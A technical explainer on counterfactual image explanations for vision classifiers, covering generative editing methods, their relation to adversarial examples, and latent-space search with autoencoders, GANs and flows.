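# Generative counterfactual images for explaining vision classifiers

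## What a counterfactual image is

A counterfactual image is an edited copy of a picture that shows what would have to change for an image classifier to put it in a different class. An image classifier is a computer model, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog" or "healthy" and "diseased". The scores come without reasons, so researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable to people, use counterfactual images to find out which visible properties the scores depend on. In most current methods, a generative model (the generator) makes the edit. This is a second neural network that has learned from many examples to produce realistic pictures.

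The idea's present form comes from work on decisions about people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 should be told, for instance, that they would have received it with an income of £45,000. The applicant does not need to know how the model works. A counterfactual image applies the same idea to pictures.

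Suppose a classifier sorts portraits into "old" and "young", and it labels a photograph of a man in glasses "old". A generator makes a copy of the portrait without the glasses, and the classifier labels the copy "young". This example resembles a real result. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), researchers at Google searched for the visual attributes that most affected a classifier of perceived age. They then asked people to describe in one to four words how the top-ranked attribute changed a face, and every participant used the word "glasses".

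### Scores, logits and the decision boundary

A classifier turns an image's pixel values into one raw number per class, called a logit. A further formula converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people often read as probabilities. With two classes, a single logit z is enough. The classifier predicts "old" if z is positive and "young" if z is negative, and the score for "old" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the portrait with glasses has a logit of 1.2 and the copy without them has a logit of −0.8, the score for "old" falls from 0.77 to 0.31.

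Researchers often measure the effect of an edit in logits, because scores flatten out near 0 and 1. A drop in the logit from 6 to 4 is as large as the drop in the example, but it lowers the score only from 0.998 to 0.982.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes, here all images with a logit of exactly zero. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives a toy example in which a classifier approves or rejects people based on their salary and number of pets. The boundary is a line on a flat chart, and one person near the line could cross it by earning €1,000 more or buying two more pets. For colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, the boundary is a surface in a space of 196,608 dimensions, which nobody can draw. A counterfactual image shows one point just beyond that surface.

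### What a heat map leaves out

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, which colours the regions that contributed most to the output. Grad-CAM, one widely used method, computes the colouring from the gradients flowing into the network's internal feature maps. On the portrait, the region around the eyes might be highlighted. The viewer can then see where the evidence is, but not whether the classifier responded to the glasses, the wrinkles behind them or the shape of the eyelids, or how that region would have to look for the answer to be "young".

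*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with birds. A heat map for a photograph of a crested auklet may mark the crown, the neck and the coloured beak. A red-faced cormorant shares many of these features, so the map poorly explains why the classifier chose auklet over cormorant, whereas the paper's counterfactual isolates the beak.

A map of important pixels cannot show properties without a location, such as size and colour, which belong to an object as a whole. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heat maps talked more about legs, outlines and tails, and less about background and colour, than participants who did not. The maps may therefore have drawn attention away from properties that mattered. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*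 (2017), 50 people judged from heat maps whether a network relied more on a picture or on a caption printed in it. The researchers knew that the network relied far more on the picture. The participants were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Those are old methods, but the results of a July 2026 test were only partly better. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated photographs, where the evidence is a statistic spread over the whole image. For each heat map, they deleted the highlighted region and checked whether the detector's output fell further than it did with a map that ignores the detector. On an early version of the detector, which classed 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map did measurably better than a random one. On the final version, twelve of seventeen maps passed on locally edited photographs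 and eight passed on fully generated ones. So heat maps can be informative, but whether they are depends on the classifier.

Heat maps work best when a cue has a fixed location. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a smile classifier on photographs with a watermark in the corner that was usually bolder for smiling people, and the heat maps clearly showed that the classifier relied on the watermark. Overlapping concepts, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are much harder to separate with heat maps.

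### The smallest realistic change

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, state the usual definition as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x})<0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}$$

Here x is the original image, x̃ is a candidate for the counterfactual image, and f is the classifier's logit, which is positive for the original. The formula selects the candidate at the smallest distance d from the original that satisfies two conditions. The first, f(x̃) < 0, places the candidate across the decision boundary, where the logit for "old" is negative. The second places it on the data manifold M, the set of images that look like real data. In the toy case with salaries and pets, a person with minus two pets lies off the manifold. Almost all possible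 images also lie off the manifold, since nearly every arrangement of pixels looks like static.

An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that both the distance and the manifold matter in practice. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam result, and asked what would have to change for a given student to get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search made race a fraction or a negative number. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's grade average had to fall from 3.7 to −1.6. The grade average has a much narrower range than the exam result, so a change that was large for a grade average added little to the distance. Once they divided each difference by the variable's typical spread, the same student needed a grade average of 3.5 and a lower exam result, which a real student could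 have.

Choosing a distance measure is harder for images. Summing pixel differences can make a slight darkening of the whole portrait count as a larger change than the loss of the glasses, although any viewer would see the missing glasses as the larger change. Without the manifold condition, the closest image across the boundary is usually an adversarial example, altered so faintly that a person sees no relevant difference. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem in 2017 and warned that counterfactuals for natural images would stay unreliable until researchers could better describe the space of real images.

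Algorithms seldom solve the problem exactly. Most alter the original image in small steps until its class changes, balancing distance from the original against the change in the classifier's output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the true minimum, so every allowed input closer to the original has the original's class. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different class, with no guarantee about nearby inputs. If the portrait without glasses is only a weak counterfactual, a smaller edit might also have changed the class.

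The counterfactual image also depends on properties of the classifier that accuracy doesn't measure. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept the main part of a network fixed and varied only the last stage, which sets the decision boundary. Predictive performance stayed largely the same, but the counterfactuals changed. Changing the predictions of two equally accurate age classifiers may therefore take different edits to the same face.

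### Validity, minimality and realism

Validity means that the edit changes the classifier's output as intended, and for the reason it appears to. Minimality means that the edit changes only what is needed to change the output. Realism means that the edited image could pass for a real one from the same source. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) lists much the same requirements and adds that the classifier should assign the new class with high confidence. This is in tension with minimality, because an image that the classifier confidently labels "young" lies further from the original than one that it only just labels "young".

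Realism also conflicts with minimality. To remove the glasses from the portrait convincingly, the generator has to invent the skin, eyebrows and lighting that the frame covered, and the classifier may respond to any of these changes. The nearest image is also not always the most useful one. Bender and colleagues describe a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", where faint changes to unrelated pixels would be enough to change the classification. They prefer a counterfactual that clearly changes the mouth and leaves everything else as it was.

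The most serious conflict is between realism and validity. When Delzer and Bender generated counterfactuals for their smile classifier, one image left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder. They call this a "false" counterfactual because the person still does not smile, but it explains the classifier accurately and is valuable for that reason. A generator that favoured natural-looking faces might have added a smile and hidden the flaw. Bender and colleagues therefore prefer a low-quality image that reveals the features the classifier uses to a high-quality one that does not. This seems right for anyone checking a classifier, though an image can also be so poor that no one can tell what it reveals.

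### How the generators work

Since nobody can write down the data manifold, a generator stands in for it: whatever the generator can produce counts as realistic.

The simplest kind is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the decoder rebuilds the image from the list, and training makes the rebuilt image closer to the original. The possible lists make up the latent space. A search there adjusts perhaps a few hundred numbers instead of 196,608 pixel values. But a plain autoencoder leaves gaps in the latent space, so a list halfway between those of two faces may decode into a blurry image.

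A variational autoencoder (VAE) closes most of the gaps. Its encoder assigns each image a small cloud of possible lists, and training pulls all the clouds towards one common bell-shaped distribution, so that they overlap. Neighbouring lists then decode to similar images, and a list drawn at random from the common distribution decodes to a plausible image, though often a somewhat blurred one. A conditional VAE has an extra input for a known property, such as whether a person is wearing glasses.

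In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random numbers into images while a second learns to tell these images from real photographs, and each improves against the other. GANs produce sharp images, but a standard GAN has no encoder, so to edit a given portrait researchers must first train one or search for the latent numbers that reproduce the face. The reproduction is never perfect, so the face may look slightly different before any edit begins. In StyleGAN, a family of GANs, single latent numbers tend to control single visible properties. Normalising flows consist only of reversible steps, so they recover the original image from its code without loss, but the code is as long as the image itself.

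To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real images in many small steps and teach a network to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image. To edit the portrait, one adds a moderate amount of noise to it and has the model remove that noise while steering the result towards "young". Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the man's appearance.

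Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that generative methods explain one black box with another. If the copy without glasses also has smoother skin, the classifier may respond to smoothness, or the generator may have introduced it for unrelated reasons. Their method uses no generator and instead shifts a small patch of the original towards pixel values that the classifier has already treated as evidence for the other class. On brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, the results stayed closer to the originals than those of generative methods. However, the method does not require the edits to look clinically plausible, and a patch of altered grey values is harder to describe than a missing pair of glasses.

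### Starting from the classifier or from a concept

In classifier-driven editing, the classifier guides the search. An algorithm computes which small change to the portrait's latent numbers would lower the logit for "old" fastest, makes that change, and repeats until the class flips. If the glasses disappear along the way, a person comparing the two pictures has to notice and name the change. The method can therefore uncover a property that no one thought of testing. It can also change several properties at once, so the viewer can't tell which of them affected the classification.

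Concept-driven editing starts with a property that a person has chosen. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a set of street photographs in which cars and bicycles mostly appear together. An explanation based on correlations may suggest that the classifier relies on cars to recognise bicycles. The direct test is to edit the cars out and see whether the score for "bicycle" changes. For real images they approximate this with a conditional VAE, which decodes the same latent vector twice, once with the concept switched on and once with it off. The average difference in the classifier's output over many such pairs measures the effect of the concept.

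The first approach sets a target change in the classifier's output and searches for an edit that produces it, while the second, concept-driven approach chooses the edit and measures the output. A concept-driven test can therefore find no effect. If the logit stays near 1.2 when the glasses are removed, the classifier does not need them for this face. The test misses any concept that is not on the list. It also relies on an edit that changes only the chosen concept, and Goyal and colleagues concede that their VAE may itself have learned to draw cars wherever there are bicycles.

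### The classifier's output and the true label

The edited portrait shows that the classifier's output depends on glasses, not that removing them makes the man younger. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation by what a belief depends on, whether or not the belief is true. For example, if someone trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, they would indeed trust him less had he been born in another month. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) put the distinction in causal terms in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. The image causes the prediction but not the man's age, which is one of the causes of the image.

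They also point out that "counterfactual" has a second meaning. In the study of causation it refers to what would have happened had one thing been different, which takes a model of how the world works to answer. If the man had been thirty years younger, his skin and hair would have differed too, and he might never have needed glasses. To avoid confusion, they call the kind of explanation described here "contrastive". In medicine the confusion could do harm, because an edited scan that a classifier labels "diseased" may be mistaken for a forecast of the illness. Kelly and colleagues insist that it is an audit of the model, so the method has worked as intended if a small change with no medical meaning produces the label "diseased".

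A single counterfactual is incomplete even as a description of the classifier. If the search removes the glasses but leaves the hair grey, hair colour may still affect the classifier's output, and a different search might have darkened the hair. In Wachter and colleagues' law student example, the closest counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white students, even though the same race-dependent network scored both groups.

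## Adversarial examples and counterfactual images

The basic method for computing a counterfactual does not include the manifold condition from the previous section's definition, and without that condition the search usually ends at an adversarial example.

Wachter and colleagues obtained this recipe by turning the training of a classifier around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match the labels. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output matches a chosen target:

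$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

As before, x is the original and d is the distance. The candidate is now x′, and the squared term is a prediction loss that grows as the classifier's output f(x′) moves away from the target y′. λ sets the balance between this loss and the distance, and the algorithm keeps raising it until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues started from several random points and kept the best result. Any optimiser that could train the classifier seemed to work equally well.

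Since 2014, other researchers had been solving nearly the same problem to make networks fail. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the class a network assigns to it. Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

### How an invisible change flips the class

The reason this happens is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get the logit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the portrait from the previous section has a logit of 3, which gives "old" a score of 0.95.

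To lower the logit, the search moves every input slightly against the sign of its weight. A change of size ε in every input lowers the logit by 150,528 × 0.01 × ε, or about 1,505ε, so the class flips once ε passes 0.002. This is about half the step of 0.004 in which an ordinary image file stores each value. Flipping the class in a saved file would mean changing roughly 76,500 of the values by one step each, which nobody could see.

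The large number of inputs makes this possible. With only 100 inputs and the same weights, each input would have to change by 3, three times its full range. The signs of the changes matter too. If they were random, a change of 0.002 in every input would typically shift the logit by about 0.008. Ordinary camera noise therefore doesn't change the class, while the search finds the pattern in which every small change pushes the logit in the same direction.

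Squared distance favours this pattern. The invisible change has a squared distance of about 0.6. Moving all 300 inputs in a 10 by 10 pixel patch across their full range also lowers the logit by 3, but has a squared distance of 300. Wachter and colleagues preferred to add up absolute differences, each divided by the variable's typical spread, because this tends to leave most variables unchanged. But without the division, the absolute differences add up to 300 for both the faint pattern and the visible patch, so this measure does not favour the change a person could see.

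Real image classifiers are not linear, but over very small steps they often behave almost as if they were. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that this near-linearity causes adversarial examples. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* recounts objections to this explanation. Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples, and that they come from tilted decision boundaries that lie close to the real data.

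### Whether the two are the same thing

When the same formula produces both helpful explanations and confusing errors, something else must account for the difference, and Wachter and colleagues suggested two possibilities. Attacks use distance measures that spread tiny changes over many variables, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few. Attacked images also seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world.

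Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that neither the sparsity and visibility of a change nor the possibility of the resulting image separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. They point to an attack that changes a single pixel, which in most cases was enough to move an image into at least one other class. Such a change could hardly be sparser, and a person can see it, but it explains nothing. They also note that adversarial images have fooled classifiers after being printed and photographed with poor cameras. Because people can come across such images, it is hard to call them impossible.

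Browne and Swift argue that generating counterfactual explanations and generating adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that they differ in what the changed numbers mean. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because income means something to the applicant. A statement about the redness of one pixel is computed the same way but is not an explanation, because the properties people care about in a picture are spread over thousands of pixels. Browne and Swift imagine an explanation based on the network's internal units, in which an image was labelled "building" because a neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and would have been labelled "car" at 0.87. But few neurons had one clear meaning, and researchers had found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

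A generator's latent variables can also supply meaningful units, but meaningful variables don't rule out attacks. *The Intriguing Relation*, by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, describes an applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The change is easy to understand, but it is still a trick. Browne and Swift could fairly answer that it is also a good explanation, because it shows that the bank's model uses the number of pets in its decision.

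Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. In his example, a perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, but a 3 could still have a counterfactual, such as a similar-looking image that really is a 9. The two concepts are therefore different, even if one image can be both.

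Freiesleben also distinguishes the two by how far each may be from the original input, though he considers this difference less essential than misclassification. A counterfactual must be the closest input with a different class, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance. An attacker may prefer a more distant example because it transfers better to other models. In an explanation, extra distance can mislead. If a loan applicant sees an alternative profile that differs in both salary and gender, she may conclude that gender mattered when a different salary alone would have changed the decision.

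The perfect classifier shows that the concepts differ, but it is less helpful for images generated for real classifiers. In the portrait whose label changes to "young" when the glasses disappear, the man is as old as before, so the edited copy is misclassified. If it lies within the chosen distance, it counts as adversarial under Freiesleben's definition, yet it clearly shows what the classifier responds to. Conversely, if the classifier wrongly labels a young woman "old", an invisible pattern that corrects the label is not adversarial under his definition, but a viewer learns nothing from it. For understanding a classifier, the more useful test is whether a person can see and name the change, and whether that change caused the score to change. The true label then shows whether the classifier was right to respond to it.

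### What the proofs establish

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, replaced the argument over definitions with a comparison of solutions. They assume that the logit is linear near the original, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, and that squared Euclidean distance measures the change. They write Wachter and colleagues' objective with λ in front of the distance and call the target logit s. The best change then has a closed form, shown here beside DeepFool's:

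$$\delta_{\text{counterfactual}}=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\|w\|^2}\,w\qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}}=\frac{-f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Both changes point along the weights. If the target is the decision boundary, so that s = 0, they differ only in the λ in the denominator of the first fraction. In the linear example ‖w‖² is about 15, so a λ of 1 leaves the logit at 0.19, just short of the boundary. The two solutions become identical as λ shrinks towards zero, and Wachter and colleagues' procedure moves towards this limit because it keeps raising the weight on the prediction loss. The paper gives a non-zero λ at which the solutions coincide, but the derivation in its appendix drops a factor of 1/λ. Restoring the factor invalidates that value, though the solutions still coincide in the limit.

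For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper bounds on the distance between the two solutions. The bounds tighten as the original input's logit approaches the target and loosen when the logit changes steeply with the input. They prove similar results for Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack.

Their experiments used tables of personal data, not images: 48,842 people in the Adult income dataset, 10,000 defendants in COMPAS and 1,000 credit applicants in German Credit, plus 5,000 artificial points. The classifiers were logistic regressions and small neural networks. All the bounds held. The researchers also ranked the variables by how much each method changed them and compared the rankings. For a counterfactual method and an attack of the same type, the highest correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings. For mismatched types on the Adult data, they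 ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

The mathematics should carry over to photographs wherever the classifier is close to linear over the small distance involved, but the experiments cannot show how often this happens. The equivalence is also less of a problem in tables, where each changed number at least belongs to a named feature.

### Explaining a robust classifier

One remedy is to change the classifier through adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image within a small limit and the network learns to give the altered image its original label. In the linear example, an attacker who can change every input by ε can lower the logit by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training against such attacks therefore penalizes a classifier that draws its evidence from a huge number of tiny weights, and favours one that relies on fewer, stronger cues.

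Standard and robust classifiers differ in the gradient of the logit, which gives the strength and direction of each pixel's effect on it. The gradient resembles noise for a standard classifier, but for a robust one it is cleaner and follows what a person would recognise as parts of the object, so a search guided by it makes recognisable changes. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) credits earlier work on robust models, led by Santurkar in 2019, Augustin in 2020 and Boreiko in 2022, with producing meaningful counterfactuals without a generator. Boreiko's method is a targeted adversarial attack that raises the probability of the target class as far as possible within a fixed distance of the original image. It would produce an invisible pattern with a standard classifier, but with a robust one it produces features of the target class, though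 sometimes with artefacts, because nothing except the classifier makes the image realistic.

The objection is that such a picture explains only the robust classifier. Suppose a hospital uses a standard classifier and an auditor trains a robust substitute on the same scans. The substitute may have learned to ignore a faint scanner artefact that the hospital's classifier depends on, and its counterfactuals would then look reassuring without showing this dependence. If the hospital adopts the robust classifier, the objection no longer applies, but robust classifiers are less accurate, which Augustin and colleagues regard as a significant restriction.

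As a compromise, Augustin and colleagues use a robust classifier's gradient to guide the edit, but only in directions that also raise the standard classifier's score for the target class. The resulting counterfactual is valid for the standard classifier, but the robust classifier still partly determines which of the many possible counterfactuals appears.

### Misleading flips on the data manifold

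The other remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and limits the search to images that a generator can produce. A generator trained on faces is unlikely to produce a precise pattern of 150,528 tiny deviations, so this should exclude the simplest attacks. An experiment by Bender and colleagues supports this. They trained a classifier on artificial images of a square against a background and searched for counterfactuals with and without a diffusion model. To detect misleading flips, they trained a second network to imitate the classifier from different starting weights and checked whether each edit also flipped the second network's prediction. It did for 96.1% of the flips found with the diffusion model, but only 41.4% of those found without it.

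Some generators are flexible enough to produce adversarial examples. When Augustin and colleagues guided a diffusion model with a standard classifier alone, the images barely changed, yet one that still looked like a ladybug was classified as a weevil with a score of 0.99. This happened even though the classifier was applied to a denoised version of the image at each step, which one might expect to remove an imperceptible pattern.

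A class flip can also mislead when the image looks natural. Suppose a generator has 300 latent numbers, and a barely noticeable step in each lowers the logit for "old" by 0.01. Together the steps lower it by 3. The resulting image shows a believable face with slightly different skin, lighting and posture, and a viewer could not tell what changed the class. Small effects add up here as they do in pixel-level adversarial examples, but there are fewer changes and each is more visible than a change to one pixel.

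Bender and colleagues, citing Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), point to a related cause. A classifier is trained on a limited number of faces, and its score can rise and fall between those faces in ways that reflect no general rule. These local dips occur along the data manifold as well as off it. A search for the smallest change tends to stop at the nearest dip, even if the same edit would not change the class of most faces. Requiring realistic images does not prevent this, because the image in the dip may be a realistic face.

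How often this happens depends heavily on the classifier. On a smile classifier trained on CelebA, a large collection of face photographs, the diffusion-based method DiME flipped every image, and 91.0% of the flips carried over to the imitation. Bender and colleagues then trained another smile classifier on copies of the photographs in which a copyright-like tag appeared mostly on smiling faces. DiME still flipped 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over. For FastDiME, a faster variant, the share that carried over fell from 78.0% to 14.8%. Each method kept its edits on the manifold in the same way for both classifiers.

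Their own method searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so it follows broad trends rather than local dips. All its flips on the tagged faces carried over. The test also relies on an imitation of the classifier, which favors this kind of method, so the gap may overstate its advantage, though hardly enough to explain rates as low as DiME's.

### When the strange change is the finding

A change that flips one network's prediction but not those of other networks reflects a peculiarity of that network, so it is a poor guide to what the network has learned in general. But if that network is deployed, the peculiarity is a real property of the system, and an attacker can exploit it. Researchers have 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle, and designed a sticker that makes image recognition software report a toaster. A method that discards every such change will make the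 classifier look more reliable than it is.

The strange changes may reflect real patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples arise from features that predict the class in the training data but that people do not use. On that view, the invisible pattern accurately shows what the classifier learned, and a realistic edit that replaces it with a visible wrinkle is the less faithful explanation. For example, the detector of AI-generated photographs described in the previous section relies on a statistic spread across the whole image. If the generator can't reproduce that statistic, or a smoothing step removes it, the explanation would have to attribute the detector's answer to something else.

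Limiting the search to realistic, nameable changes therefore makes sense for someone who wants to know which visible properties sway an age classifier. Someone who has to decide whether the classifier is safe to use should also run the unrestricted search. The resulting image isn't worth looking at, but the search measures the smallest change that flips the label. For the linear classifier that change is 0.002, and it would be the same whether or not removing the glasses also changed the label.

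## Searching the latent space of autoencoders, GANs and flows

To keep the search among realistic images, an algorithm can adjust a generator's latent numbers instead of the pixels. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, write the usual objective as

$$\min_{z'}\; L_{\text{class}}\big(f(g(z')),\,y'\big)+\lambda\, d\big(g(z),\,g(z')\big)$$

Here g is the decoder of an autoencoder or the generator of a GAN, z is the latent vector for the original image, and z′ is the candidate latent vector. Like Wachter and colleagues' objective, this one balances a prediction loss against a distance, but λ now multiplies the distance instead of the prediction loss, and the distance is measured from the reconstruction of the original image.

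For the portrait of the man in glasses, the encoder turns the photograph into z, and the classifier scores the decoded face. Backpropagation then computes how the logit would change with a small change in each latent number. The search shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the logit, decodes the new list, and repeats until the logit turns negative.

Two methods from 2019 illustrate the basic approach. REVISE, by Joshi and colleagues, searches the latent space of a generative model, typically a VAE, for a minimal change that alters the classifier's prediction. Liu and colleagues edit images with a GAN, guided by the classifier's gradient. Later methods mostly address problems with this approach.

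### What the decoder filters out

Let ∇f be the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels. Ignoring the distance term, a pixel search with step size η changes the image by −η∇f. In a latent search, the gradient first passes back through the decoder. The decoder's Jacobian J is a table of how much each pixel value changes when each latent number changes. The latent gradient is therefore Jᵀ∇f, and moving the latent numbers by −ηJᵀ∇f changes the decoded image by roughly J times that amount:

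$$\Delta x_{\text{pixel}}=-\eta\,\nabla f\qquad\qquad \Delta x_{\text{latent}}\approx-\eta\,JJ^{\top}\nabla f$$

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 independent patterns. With 512 latent numbers, the matrix JJᵀ can only produce steps that combine 512 of them, and it filters out the rest.

The filter also reweights the patterns that remain. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures how far a small latent step moves the image. For a step of size α in direction n, the squared change is about α²nᵀJᵀJn, so some directions change the image much more than others. If a unit step in one of the generator's principal directions changes the image by a length s, JJᵀ multiplies the gradient's component along that change by s².

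Suppose the portrait's pixel gradient has a strength of 1 along the frame of the glasses, 5 along a skin texture and 50 along a pattern of static. The generator can easily change the frame (s = 10), can vary the texture only a little (s = 0.5) and cannot draw the static (s = 0). A pixel step changes the three in the ratio 1 : 5 : 50, so it is mostly static. A latent step changes them in the ratio 100 : 1.25 : 0, so it mostly fades the glasses.

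This gives the search the protection it needs against adversarial patterns, but it also biases the edit. In the example, the classifier is five times as sensitive to the texture as to the frame, yet the frame visibly changes while the skin stays much the same. The edit does show a change that flips the class, but it doesn't rank the properties by how much the classifier depends on them, because the generator also influences which properties change.

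### Exact reconstruction with a flow

The loop starts from a rebuilt image, and an autoencoder never rebuilds the original perfectly. If the original portrait has a logit of 1.2, the rebuilt one 0.9 and the edited one −0.8, then 0.3 of the apparent drop of 2.0 came from compression, not from the glasses. Comparing the edited image with the rebuilt one gives a fairer measure. This correction is covered in a later section.

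*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals* (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2023) searches the latent space of a normalising flow. As Li and colleagues describe the method, it follows the gradient in that space to maximise the probability of the target class, then maps the result back to an image. Because every step of a flow is reversible, the search starts from the original image itself rather than an approximate reconstruction.

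A flow is reversible and has as many latent numbers as the image has pixel values, so it can draw any pattern, including static, but it still changes the size of each pattern. The simplest case is a linear flow, x = Az, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution. The Jacobian is then A, and JJᵀ = AAᵀ is the covariance matrix of the images, the table of how strongly pixel values vary together. A latent step therefore favours changes that are common among real images. If the static pattern from the example has a typical spread of 0.01 in the data, its part of the gradient shrinks from 50 to 0.005, while the part along the glasses grows from 1 to 100. Real flows are not linear, but a well-trained one has to rescale patterns in a similar way to reproduce the data. Because the static shrinks without vanishing, this is a weaker barrier than a decoder that cannot draw it.

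Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) write in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* that flows trained directly on pixels may also learn correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of meaningful content. Their method, PLACE, therefore goes back to using an autoencoder, with a flow only to estimate how probable a latent vector is for the target class. It optimises for a high probability, a changed class, a short distance in latent space and a low LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance between images.

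A comparison of PLACE with REVISE and CLARITY, another latent-space method, used handwritten digits and a smile classifier for CelebA faces at 256 by 256 pixels. All three methods flipped every image, but the quality of the faces varied widely. PLACE reached an LPIPS distance of 0.21, CLARITY 0.244 and REVISE 0.952. Cao and colleagues measured 0.555 between randomly paired faces from another generator, so REVISE's faces probably looked little like the people it started from. The flow still gave REVISE's faces a slightly higher log probability (−1,909) than PLACE's (−1,951), so it can assign a high probability to a latent vector that decodes into a poor picture. On digits the probability term worked as intended, with a log probability of −121 for PLACE and −136 for REVISE, but PLACE changed the images somewhat more.

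### When the search stalls

A search can also stop before the class changes, because the pull towards the target class weakens as the search advances, while the pull back towards the original grows. Suppose each unit of latent movement a lowers the portrait's logit for "old" by 1, and the distance term is λa². With the usual cross-entropy loss, the pull towards "young" equals the current score for "old", which falls from 0.77 at the start to 0.5 at the decision boundary. The pull back is 2λa. At λ = 0.1 the two balance at a logit of about −0.59, past the decision boundary at 0. At λ = 0.3 they balance at 0.26, and the man is still classified as "old". Wachter and colleagues deal with this case by raising the weight on the prediction until the class changes.

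Latent search works poorly when the gradient fades inside the network. Cao and colleagues ran the basic search on Morpho-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with measurable shapes, using 1,000 steps per image and a very small distance weight. Only 82.8% of the edits ended in the target class, and many did not resemble the target digit. When they built the autoencoder with ReLU units, which output zero and pass back no gradient for negative inputs, the counterfactuals did not change at all. With ten classes, the path from one digit to another may also pass through regions that belong to a third.

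Lenkiewicz and colleagues likewise report that REVISE reaches a plateau near the decision boundary, although it changed the predicted class of every image in their tests. Whether the search stalls therefore depends on the network and the settings. To address this, CLARITY trains several classifiers directly in the latent space, because their combined boundary is smoother. This requires extra training, and anyone auditing a deployed classifier should check that the final image also changes that classifier's prediction.

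### Training the generator to shift the score

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) removed the search. They trained a GAN that takes an image and a desired change δ in the classifier's score, and returns an edited image whose score has shifted by that amount. Users can vary δ to see the image change gradually from one class to the other.

The method divides the range of scores from 0 to 1 into equal bins. With steps of 0.1 there are ten, and the portrait, with a score of 0.77 for "old", falls into the eighth. An encoder E compresses the image, and the generator G receives the latent list along with the number of the wanted bin. In training, E and G minimise a weighted sum of four losses while the discriminator D, the GAN's second network, works against them:

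$$\min_{E,G}\max_{D}\;\lambda_{\text{GAN}}L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda_f L_f+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\,(L_{\text{rec}}+L_{\text{cyc}})$$

L_GAN is the standard GAN adversarial loss, except that D also receives the bin number, so an image must look real for its bin. L_f links the edit to the classifier through two terms. The first trains D to treat the bins as ordered. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the requested score and the classifier's score for the edited image. If the requested score is 0.3, the divergence is about 0.02 when the edited image scores 0.4 and about 0.34 when it scores 0.7.

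The last two losses protect the rest of the picture:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\|x-G(E(x),c_0)\|_1\qquad L_{\text{cyc}}=\|x-G(E(x_\delta),c_0)\|_1$$

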